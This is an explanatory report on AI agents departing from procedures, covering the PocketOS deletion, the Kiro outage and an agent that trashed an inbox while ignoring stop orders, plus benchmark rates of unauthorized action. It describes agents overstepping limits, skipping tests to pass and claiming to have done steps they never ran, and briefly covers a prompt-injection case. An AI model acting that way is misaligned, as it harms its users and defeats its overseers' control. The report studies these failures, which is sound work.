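# How much harm an AI agent can do when it departs from documented procedures, and how to contain it

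## What counts as a departure from a documented procedure?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change other systems, such as a customer database or a payment service. Organisations often give an agent a documented procedure, which sets out which steps to take, under what conditions, and what never to do. The agent still chooses each action itself, and it sometimes departs from the procedure by taking an action that is not allowed, skipping a step or taking steps in the wrong order. The harm ranges from none to the loss of a company's data, depending on which systems the agent can reach, how soon anyone notices and whether anyone can reverse the action.

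A small invented case makes the terms concrete. A shop runs an agent that handles refund requests under this procedure:

1. Find the customer's order.
2. Confirm that the warehouse has received the returned goods.
3. Confirm that nobody has refunded the order before.
4. Pay the refund to the card that the customer used.
5. Record the payment in the refund log.

If the refund exceeds $200, or if a record is missing, the agent must stop and ask a supervisor.

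### How an agent carries out a task

The model can act on the payment service only through a surrounding program, the harness, which acts on the text the model produces. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a final message, which may be an answer or a question for the user. If the model requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final report.

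In the shop, the model might first request a lookup of order 4417. The harness runs the search and appends the result (a $60 kettle, delivered nine days ago), and the model then requests the warehouse record. Nothing in the harness forces the second request. The procedure is text in the same prompt as the order and the customer's message, and it makes the right next call likely but doesn't rule out other calls.

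A programmer could instead write the refund procedure as a fixed script. The script either pays or stops because the order is missing, the goods have not arrived, an earlier refund exists or the sum exceeds $200, so a tester can try all five outcomes. An agent that can make ten calls, choosing from eight tools each time, has 8¹⁰ possible sequences of calls, about 1.07 billion, before counting the different orders, cards and amounts it could enter in each.

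Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between workflows, which run models and tools along predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs the process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. The shop therefore wants its agent to have the same freedom that makes departures possible, so that it can handle cases like a customer who returns two items out of three in a box with somebody else's order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that conventional software fixes in code which component can call which, while an agent works out its path during the run. Two paths to the same goal may touch different systems, so permission to take one does not necessarily cover the other.

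### Procedure, authorization and permission

Three separate limits apply to the refund agent. The procedure sets out how to make a refund. Authorization is what the responsible person, here the customer-service manager, has allowed the agent to do. Permission is what the technical systems let it do. The agent holds a key to the shop's payment account that works for any order in the account and any amount. An agent can break any one of these limits while staying within the other two.

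| What happens | Procedure | Authorization | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a refund of order 4417. The agent pays without checking the warehouse record. | Crossed | Respected | Respected |
| The manager asks which of ten requests qualify. The agent makes every check correctly, then pays the seven that do. | Respected | Crossed | Respected |
| The manager asks for a refund at a sister shop with its own payment account. The agent makes every check, tries to pay, and the payment service rejects the key. | Respected | Respected | Crossed |

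When an agent lacks permission for a request, such as a payment, the system returns an error and no money moves. If the system honours the request, the agent had permission in the technical sense, even if nobody meant it to. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, for example, an agent used a token it had found on the user's machine, and the hosting company's interface treated the request like any other (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

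*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) distinguishes breaches of authorization from breaches of procedure by whether the user allowed that class of action at all. An agent exceeds its authorization if it books a hotel when the user wanted a comparison. If the user did ask for a booking, the agent breaks procedure by making it without confirming the price and date.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes permission from authorization using two sets. P is the set of actions the system permits, and D is the subset that someone has assigned to the agent. A violation is an action in P \ D, permitted but not assigned, that changes the state of another agent's resource. Kanchi compares it to an engineer who has access to live systems and restarts another team's service without being asked. The restart is an unauthorized change even though nothing blocked it.

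Kanchi argues that no organisation can close this gap by configuration, because permissions follow roles and change slowly while assignments change by the hour. This seems too strong as a general claim, since Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that tie credentials to a single task or even a single call. Kanchi's claim does apply to any company whose agents share one broad service account. The notation also leaves out the sister shop in the table. D need not lie inside P, because a manager can authorize a refund that the key does not cover.

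Authorization is the hardest limit to locate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, observe that conventional software either permits an action or forbids it, whereas agents receive their authority largely through ordinary language. "Deal with the refunds this afternoon" may or may not cover a $190 refund to a customer who has already had three. For their tests, which derive from 44 documented cases, Zhang and colleagues give each task an instruction, criteria for completing it and a handwritten list of actions that are not authorized. A judge can then check a run against the list. But whoever wrote the list has already settled the ambiguity, and a busy manager rarely does that before giving an instruction.

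Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not change the agent's permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats such instructions as useful steering and places enforcement at the point where a consequential action takes effect. A research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker even though it is not authorized to place one. The $200 rule in the refund procedure is also steering, since it exists only as a sentence in the prompt.

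### Types of departure

Departures from the refund procedure fall into five types:

- Skipped step: the agent pays without looking at the warehouse record.
- Changed order: it pays, and looks at the warehouse record afterwards.
- Added action: it makes the refund correctly and then sends the customer a $20 voucher as well.
- Wrong target: it carries out every step, but on order 4471 instead of 4417.
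- Continuing past a stop: the refund comes to $340, and the agent pays it without asking the supervisor.

Researchers describe close equivalents in business and test settings. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on an evaluation of 35 enterprise agents, lists agents that skip an authentication check before handling the customer's request, and agents that ask why a customer is cancelling before checking whether the customer is eligible to cancel. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, a model that was restoring electrical power left the standby battery off, saying that this belonged to the electrical-fire procedure. In other failures in that test, a model read a sign that a safety requirement was unmet and proceeded anyway. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to delete an old draft and also deletes the final proposal. In another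 of their examples, a payment request times out with an unknown result, and the agent arranges shipment anyway.

There is an established method for finding such differences. Conformance checking, a branch of business-process analysis, compares a recorded sequence of activities with a prescribed one. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe alignment as its most advanced technique. An algorithm looks for the allowed sequence closest to the recorded one, and charges a cost for each activity that is missing from the record or inserted into it. The run's degree of conformance, its fitness, is then:

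fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

If each missing or inserted activity adds 1 to the alignment cost, a refund run that skips the warehouse check has a best-alignment cost of 1. If nothing matched, the cost would be 9, from the four recorded activities and the five prescribed ones, so the run's fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. A run that skips the log entry also scores 0.89, although the missing check may lose the shop a kettle and the missing entry takes up a minute of a clerk's time. The score therefore helps to find departures but doesn't measure how much harm they do. Moving the warehouse check to after the payment counts as one activity missing and one inserted, for a fitness of 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. Refunding the wrong order scores 1 because the sequence of activities is right. To catch that error, the comparison has to include the data in each step,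 as some newer conformance methods do.

The method also requires a procedure precise enough to compute with, and judgements about agent runs are often less precise. Three annotators with detailed guidelines decided whether to accept each of 1,147 candidate runs into HINTBench, and all three agreed on 816 (71%).

### Harmless departures and harmful compliance

Zhang and colleagues open with the case of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and Emily lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because she had not delegated the decision and may have to answer for what her agent does.

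Runs that reach the right outcome can still contain many departures. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with perfect outcome scores on a customer-service benchmark, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. Many of the violations were slight. Across all the study's Claude runs, 449 of 723 violations were cases of sending the customer text and making a tool call in the same message, which the rules prohibited. Others carried some risk, such as doing arithmetic in prose instead of calling the required calculator.

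An agent can also do harm by following the procedure. If a fault in the warehouse system marks every parcel as received, an agent that follows the five steps exactly will pay for goods that never came back. If it instead stops to ask a supervisor about the sudden flood of returns, it departs from the procedure but saves the shop money. An agent can also do harm while acting within its authority. In Kanchi's simulated queue of security incidents, software blocked agents from acting on each other's incidents, but an agent still overstated the severity of its own, which delayed the other agent's work.

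### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers met this problem in human work decades ago. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work as imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should go, and work as done as how someone actually does it, in a particular case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics, in particular Ombredane and Faverge's *L'analyse du travail* (1955). People who write procedures make assumptions about working conditions as well as the work itself, and the tools, time and information they assume may be missing on the day. They usually write at a distance from the work and get little feedback from it. Hollnagel concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, and that organisations should use the difference between work as imagined and work as done to learn about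 the work.

People often depart from procedures to make them work. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft mechanics who improvise because they lack the right part or have half an hour to turn round an aircraft with many defects. Their supervisors see the signature and assume that the mechanic followed the manual. Workers in a labour dispute can bring an organisation nearly to a halt by obeying every rule. Dekker also argues that work that ends safely may contain just as many deviations as work that ends in an accident. A study that named pilots' deviations as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents therefore does little to show that deviations cause accidents, because it counted them only after accidents.

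In some of Dekker's cases, people died while following procedure. The firefighters who died at Mann Gulch in 1949 were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required. In 1998 the captain of an airliner with smoke in the cockpit near Halifax, Nova Scotia, insisted on working through the checklists, while the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent. The aircraft crashed, killing all 229 people aboard. It is uncertain whether a faster descent would have saved them, and Dekker treats that uncertainty as part of the problem. Someone facing a surprise can fail to adapt or can try an adaptation that fails, and more pressure to comply makes failures to adapt more likely.

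Much of this also applies to agents. Whoever wrote the refund procedure may not have planned for an outage of the warehouse system, when every request lacks a record and so goes to the supervisor. An experienced clerk would check the courier's delivery record instead, and so might the agent. This substitution serves the purpose of the check but is still a departure. A manager who finds forty of them in the records learns that the procedure needs a rule for outages. Both of the failures Dekker describes also seem to occur among agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counted 863 cases of agents violating explicit instructions, 763 of agents leaving the expected course, and 35 of agents failing to adapt when circumstances changed. Users probably notice a broken instruction more readily than a missed chance to adapt, so failures to adapt probably make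 up a larger share than they do in these counts.

Agents differ most from Dekker's mechanics in where their departures come from. The mechanics have a trained sense of what matters, teach one another their shortcuts and drift from the rules gradually, so their practice is stable enough to study. An agent's departures can change from one attempt to the next. *AeroCopilotBench* records models omitting a step that they had carried out in another run of the same type of scenario. A mechanic can also usually explain a shortcut, but some models in the cockpit tests claimed at the end to have completed steps they never executed. A manager who wants to know how the work was done therefore has to read the record of tool calls.

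Abdelwahab, whose company Railway hosted the PocketOS database, adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This is one company's impression, and Railway has an interest in the matter. If it is even roughly right, it weakens the case for giving agents the latitude Dekker would give skilled people, because his argument depends on those people's ability to judge when an adaptation is safe.

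### Departures without an attacker

These departures can all happen without an attacker, when users are honest, tools work as described and nobody has planted false instructions in what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues restrict HINTBench to these conditions, and Kanchi says the common case involves a careless instruction and a menu that lists too many tools, with no adversary.

Departures from procedure are different from deliberate misuse, in which a user orders the harm, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in a web page or message. This report uses those problems only for comparison, which is useful because an attacker who takes over an agent gains the agent's access. Kanchi cites an agent in the Cline software project that sorted incoming issue reports and used the same credentials as the system that published new versions. An attacker hijacked the agent by prompt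 injection, and the shared credentials led to an unauthorized release of a tool with millions of users.

The definition doesn't depend on motive either. Kanchi's detector classifies an action from the record of who owned the resource and what changed, without inferring intent. By that standard, an agent that misreads the $200 rule and one that disregards it make the same departure.

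## What damage have agents done after leaving their instructions?

Most public accounts of damage by agents come from the people who suffered it or from companies whose products played a part, and these accounts often conflict. Three cases between December 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to trace from the agent's task to the repair. In one of them, at Amazon, the agent may not have broken an instruction.

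### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company, sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they reach customers. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the agent's task as routine in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

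Cursor gives its agent standing instructions, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. The agent later quoted a rule that forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover storage at a hosting company, but the agent still exceeded its authorization because nobody had asked it to delete anything.

When a login credential did not match what the system expected, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (in effect, a disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a key, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, which the live service ran on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

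When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the case, objects that a model produces such text by predicting a plausible answer from its prompt, and that the text does not explain what the model did earlier. That objection seems right, so the answer is poor evidence of why the agent sent the request, though it is fair evidence that the rules were in the prompt.

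Crane and Railway agree that the token could do far more than PocketOS needed. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete production data. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights, and says customers could not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replies that narrower types existed and that this token had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

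Each side is partly right on this point. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a version from before the incident, lists a project token that works in only one environment, so Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited that way. He was right that they could not be limited by operation. The Daily WTF's commentator tried creating a token and found no way to allow domain changes but not deletions. A staging-only token would have made the agent's request fail. But if Crane's token was for managing the live service's domains, even the narrowest one Railway offered would have let the agent delete the database.

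The damage reached the rental firms' customers, who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning and found that the firms had no record of them. The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it, then spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up within those three months had no account in the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

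Railway recovered the deleted data from off-site backups it kept for disasters, although Crane had written on Saturday that three months of reservations were gone and early reports had treated the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), a follow-up to the site's earlier report of the loss, describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, which helps to explain why Crane believed they were gone too. He says the customer has all its data back, but he doesn't give the age of the copy Railway restored, so a small amount of recent data may still be missing.

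*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still had not been told whether the data could be recovered. Most of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the wait for someone who knew about the off-site copies and could use them. Press accounts such as *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) give an outage of more than 30 hours, a figure that seems to come from Crane's post, which he wrote at about that point. By then customers were working again with old data, and the missing months of data were restored on Sunday or Monday, depending on the account.

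Crane first blamed the incident on Cursor and Railway. He later accepted part of the blame in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Railway has since changed its service to delay deletions through this route by 48 hours.

### Kiro at Amazon, December 2025

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system in mid-December. According to four people familiar with the matter, cited in The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The system was Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in one of two AWS regions in mainland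 China.

Neither the newspaper's sources, as The Decoder relays them, nor Amazon's replies give the wording of the task or any limits the engineers set. Kiro may have gone beyond its instructions, or the engineers may have given it a problem and left the method open. The engineers departed from normal practice more clearly than Kiro did, because they went ahead without the second person's approval that AWS would usually require for such a change.

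Kiro could delete the environment because AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company also said that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user configures it otherwise, but did not say how this engineer had configured it.

Amazon published a statement the day after the report. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage or databases, and that it received no inquiries from customers. It didn't confirm or deny that the interruption lasted 13 hours, or explain how the engineers restored the service. Amazon says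 it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

AWS employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon agent, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage. Amazon first replied that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, then said in a statement that the claim that a second event affected AWS was "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something went wrong outside AWS's services.

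The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon explained why the deletion was possible, and did not deny in its statement that Kiro chose it. The outage required both the choice and the permission. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion with an error message, and Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair.

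Amazon's comparison with other tools is accurate, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. But whether the agent made the outage more likely depends on how often agents and engineers with equal permissions choose to delete things they shouldn't. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the user. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and at least one, a senior employee, didn't blame only the agent. This employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

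People outside Amazon gave the same two explanations for the PocketOS case. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione calls the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". He runs Keeper Security, which sells access controls, so he has a commercial interest in blaming poor access control.

The invented refund agent shows why it still matters which cause an organisation works on. Suppose 1,000 refund requests a year exceed $200, and the agent pays 1% of them without asking the supervisor, making ten unauthorized payments. A model that broke the rule a tenth as often would make one. A $200 cap on the payment key would prevent all ten without changing the model or the prompt, so the shop should fix the key first for this departure.

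The cap does not stop the agent from refunding $60 for a kettle that was never returned. The agent must be able to pay $60 refunds to do its job, so the outcome depends on whether it checks the warehouse record. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the agent presumably never needed permission to delete production data for a routine task in staging. It is harder to judge whether the agent in the Amazon case needed its permissions without knowing what the engineers had asked for.

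### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

An agent that clears out email must be able to delete messages to carry out what the user approves. Summer Yue, who directs alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave such a task to OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a computer at home. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

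Yue asked the agent to look through her main inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the same approach had worked well for weeks on a small trial inbox.

The agent began deleting messages from the main inbox without approval. In a comment in one of its commands, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. In another comment, it wrote a note to keep looping until the old mail was gone. Yue, who was watching on her phone, asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03, the last time in capitals. It kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

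The agent's access to the account let it both read and delete, and only Yue's instruction told it to wait before deleting.

In the posts Willison reproduces, Yue doesn't say how many messages the agent deleted or whether she got them back. TechBriefly puts the number at more than 200, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, gives it as "hundreds". The agent's comment refers to trashing mail, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have lost little or nothing permanently.

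Yue's own explanation circulated most widely. She wrote that her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits within what the model can process. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. Someone else suggested that standing instructions to be proactive might have caused the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had removed all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something and had not worked that part out.

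Compaction could plausibly explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the run ended, or the model may have received them and continued, and the screenshot doesn't show which.

If Yue is right, her agent acted after it had lost the instruction. The PocketOS agent could still quote its rules after the deletion, so they were probably in its prompt when it sent the request. A harness that never drops an instruction might therefore have prevented Yue's incident, but probably not the PocketOS deletion.

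### What collections of cases can show

Several organisations collect reports like these. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits if the number looks alarming. Even so, a collection like this can establish that a type of harm happens and show which conditions recur together, such as an agent trying to repair something while holding credentials that give it broad access. An organisation can use it as a list of situations to test.

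The accuracy of the entries depends on the reports behind them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, and this entry dates from 27 April, just as Crane's recovery was becoming known. A reader who relied on it would put the case in the wrong category of harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Amazon outage more carefully, qualifying each claim with "reportedly" and including Amazon's denial. But an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause, so anyone who counted cases by that label would treat one side of the dispute as a finding.

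The same caution applies to other reports of loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season. The loss may be as bad as it sounds, but Crane's loss also looked permanent on the first day.

Collections of incidents also depend heavily on who discloses them. The PocketOS deletion became public because the company's founder wrote a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. Yue posted about her own inbox. The Amazon outage reached the press about two months later, through employees who spoke anonymously. Amazon said no customer had asked about it. A company that quickly restores a deleted table has little reason to tell anyone, so the true number of cases is surely larger than any published count, though how much larger is a guess.

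Collections of incidents contain almost nothing but runs that ended badly, a weakness Dekker also found in the study of pilots' deviations. Crane's post has the same weakness. He lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including an agent that continued after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and concludes that there is a pattern. The list shows that his case was not the first, but a popular tool will accumulate such complaints even if it fails very rarely.

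To get a rate, one has to divide the number of harmful runs by the number of all runs in which the same harm could have occurred:

rate = harmful runs ÷ runs at risk

Cyera's count of 188 cases doesn't show how often such cases occur, because the rate also depends on the total number of runs. If each case was one run and none went unreported, the rate would be about 1 in 5,300 for a million runs and about 1 in 5.3 million for a billion. A rise to 376 cases the following year wouldn't show that agents had become more dangerous either, because companies might have run ten times as many of them.

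For most decisions, the rate of harm should be calculated only from runs in which the agent was able to cause that harm. Adding a million runs by agents that can only read an inbox would lower the overall rate without making any deletion less likely. A company that is about to give an agent the power to delete needs to know how often agents with that power have misused it. It is more likely to find this in its own records than in a public collection, provided that it also logs the runs in which nothing went wrong.

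## Why do agents depart from procedures, and how often?

Unlike collections of incidents, controlled tests count all runs, so they can be used to measure how often agents depart from their instructions. The rate ranged from 0% in some tests to 100% in others, and much of the difference depends on what the agent encountered during the task.

### What leads an agent to depart

An agent can depart from a procedure because an instruction allows more than one reading. Under the refund procedure, an agent must confirm that the warehouse has received the returned goods. If a customer returns two items out of three, an agent may treat that condition as met and refund all three. Zhang and colleagues list 14 conditions that lead agents to exceed their authorization. Five of them lie in the user's instructions or settings: an ambiguous phrase, a vague limit, an old instruction that still seems to apply,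 conflicting goals with no ranking, and a standing setting that contradicts the current request. Procedures for human staff often contain such gaps. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic's procedure that tells staff in two separate steps to verify a patient's insurance, without explaining how to do it or why they should do it twice, so an agent has to guess what experienced staff may already know.

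A clear instruction can also get lost. The harness may drop it when shortening a long conversation, as Summer Yue believes happened with her inbox, or it may stay in the prompt among so much other text that it no longer affects what the model does. Results from SOP-Bench, a set of business tasks with written procedures, fit the second explanation but don't establish it. Agents got 28% of tasks right with a video-annotation procedure of 4,492 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 84% right with a fraud procedure of 2,576 tokens, even though the fraud procedure has six times as many decision points. But the video task also came with 26 tools, and the agent needed only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%, so length was not the only problem.

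Sometimes the agent has the right rule but is wrong about the system it is working on. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's account of security tests in which Claude models compromised three outside organisations "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". More ordinary sources of error include outdated documentation and notes from an earlier session. If the warehouse changes its code "R" from "received" to "return requested", the refund agent will pay for goods the customer still has, and its report will list every step as done.

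Agents look for workarounds when they meet obstacles. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, complying takes more steps than an available shortcut. In an early version of Kanchi's simulated queue of security incidents, 43 of 44 unauthorized actions came from an agent that was waiting for a shared resource. The refund agent faces the same situation when the warehouse system is down, because asking the supervisor delays the refund, while the payment tool still lets the agent pay it immediately.

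Training may make agents more likely to take the shortcut. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose the scoring checks only whether the right customers got refunds, and 96 of 100 practice requests are valid. An agent that approves every request without looking at the warehouse record gets 96 right. If it always looked, but the extra calls made it run out of time on five requests, it would get 95, so training would favour skipping the check.

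The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect, because none of the studies discussed here compares models trained with different rewards. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 127 user reports of agents that passed a check while missing its purpose. In one, an agent that was supposed to make failing software tests pass marked them to be skipped. Rewarding only the outcome could produce that behaviour, but so could a prompt that specifies only passing tests.

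### How often agents exceed their authorization

Zhang and colleagues tested four recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for 24 configurations. Each configuration attempted 286 tasks once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one unauthorized action in 1,315 runs (19.2%). Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

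In the test environment, agents could take the unauthorized action but also had a way to comply. GLM 5.3 drafted the list of unauthorized actions for each task and GPT-5.6 Sol checked it, although both models were also being tested. After each run, Claude Opus 5.5 read the record and evidence of what had changed, such as the final contents of files and the text of sent messages. Any action that matched the list counted as a violation, even if it caused no harm.

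A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with the model on 97. In one disputed run, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person called this a violation, but the model did not, because the task's list of prohibited disclosures covered only the full data export. The 19.2% rate excludes unauthorized actions that weren't on a task's list, so the true rate on these tasks may be higher.

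Zhang and colleagues also report that agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. These figures cover only 87 matched pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same instruction, setting and list of unauthorized actions, but the source of the pressure differs. In the benign version, something ordinary tempts the agent, such as an urgent item next to the one it is meant to handle. In the malicious version, someone has planted a command or a forged approval. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and all four models exceeded their authorization more often under benign pressure.

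One plausible explanation is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, while an urgent email from a colleague looks like part of the job. The result shows that most of the problem remains without an attacker. Attackers could still be the greater danger, because the malicious versions used fixed texts and a real attacker can keep trying. The overall rate of 19.2% combines the two kinds of pressure, since 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious element.

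A violation occurred in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within bounds. More reasoning barely changed the overall violation rate (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), but its effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The violation rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in runs where it did not. This is weak evidence that asking prevents violations, because in 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and a violation, the agent asked only after its first unauthorized action. The simulated user also knew exactly which actions to refuse, but a busy customer-service manager may not.

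A smaller experiment suggests that some agents commit violations fairly consistently on certain tasks and rarely on others. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations, which gives 720 combinations of agent and task. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of the combinations would have at least one violation in the three runs, but only 24.3% did. A tester who repeats a task that went wrong will therefore often reproduce the problem.

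### When permissions exceed the assignment

Kanchi changed one condition at a time to find out what makes an agent use a permission outside its assignment. Two agents each prepared a software release on shared machines. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release, but its permissions also let it cancel the other agent's jobs. The prompts varied in three ways: whether an agent was scored on its own result or on beating the other agent, whether the suggested actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the text stated what the agent would gain by interfering. The tool for interfering was available in every condition.

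The table shows how many runs out of 52 contained an unauthorized action.

| Score depends on | Interference in the menu | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

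The first row combines four conditions, each with 52 runs per model. Permission was the same in every row, so it can't explain why the numbers differ, but without it the other release would have been safe in every row.

Kanchi argues that it was possible to follow the procedures and still meet the round 12 deadline, because a simulation of the best possible play finished the release by round 9 or 10. But the agent that started behind didn't complete its own release in any of 1,247 runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents rejected a compliant approach they were capable of carrying out.

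A repaired version of the incident queue gives better evidence. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. When software blocked those actions, both agents resolved their incidents in all 40 runs with each model, so a compliant route existed and the agents could follow it.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, took no unauthorized action in 100 runs. Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 took unauthorized action in 9 out of 10 runs in the condition most likely to provoke it. The improvement looks real, but the 100 runs include conditions in which older models also rarely or never interfered, and with a result of 0 out of 10, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The newer models mostly explained their refusals by citing harm or unfairness to the other agent. Only about 28% of the explanations mentioned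 who owned the task, so these models might behave differently when an unauthorized action looks harmless.

### How often agents complete written procedures correctly

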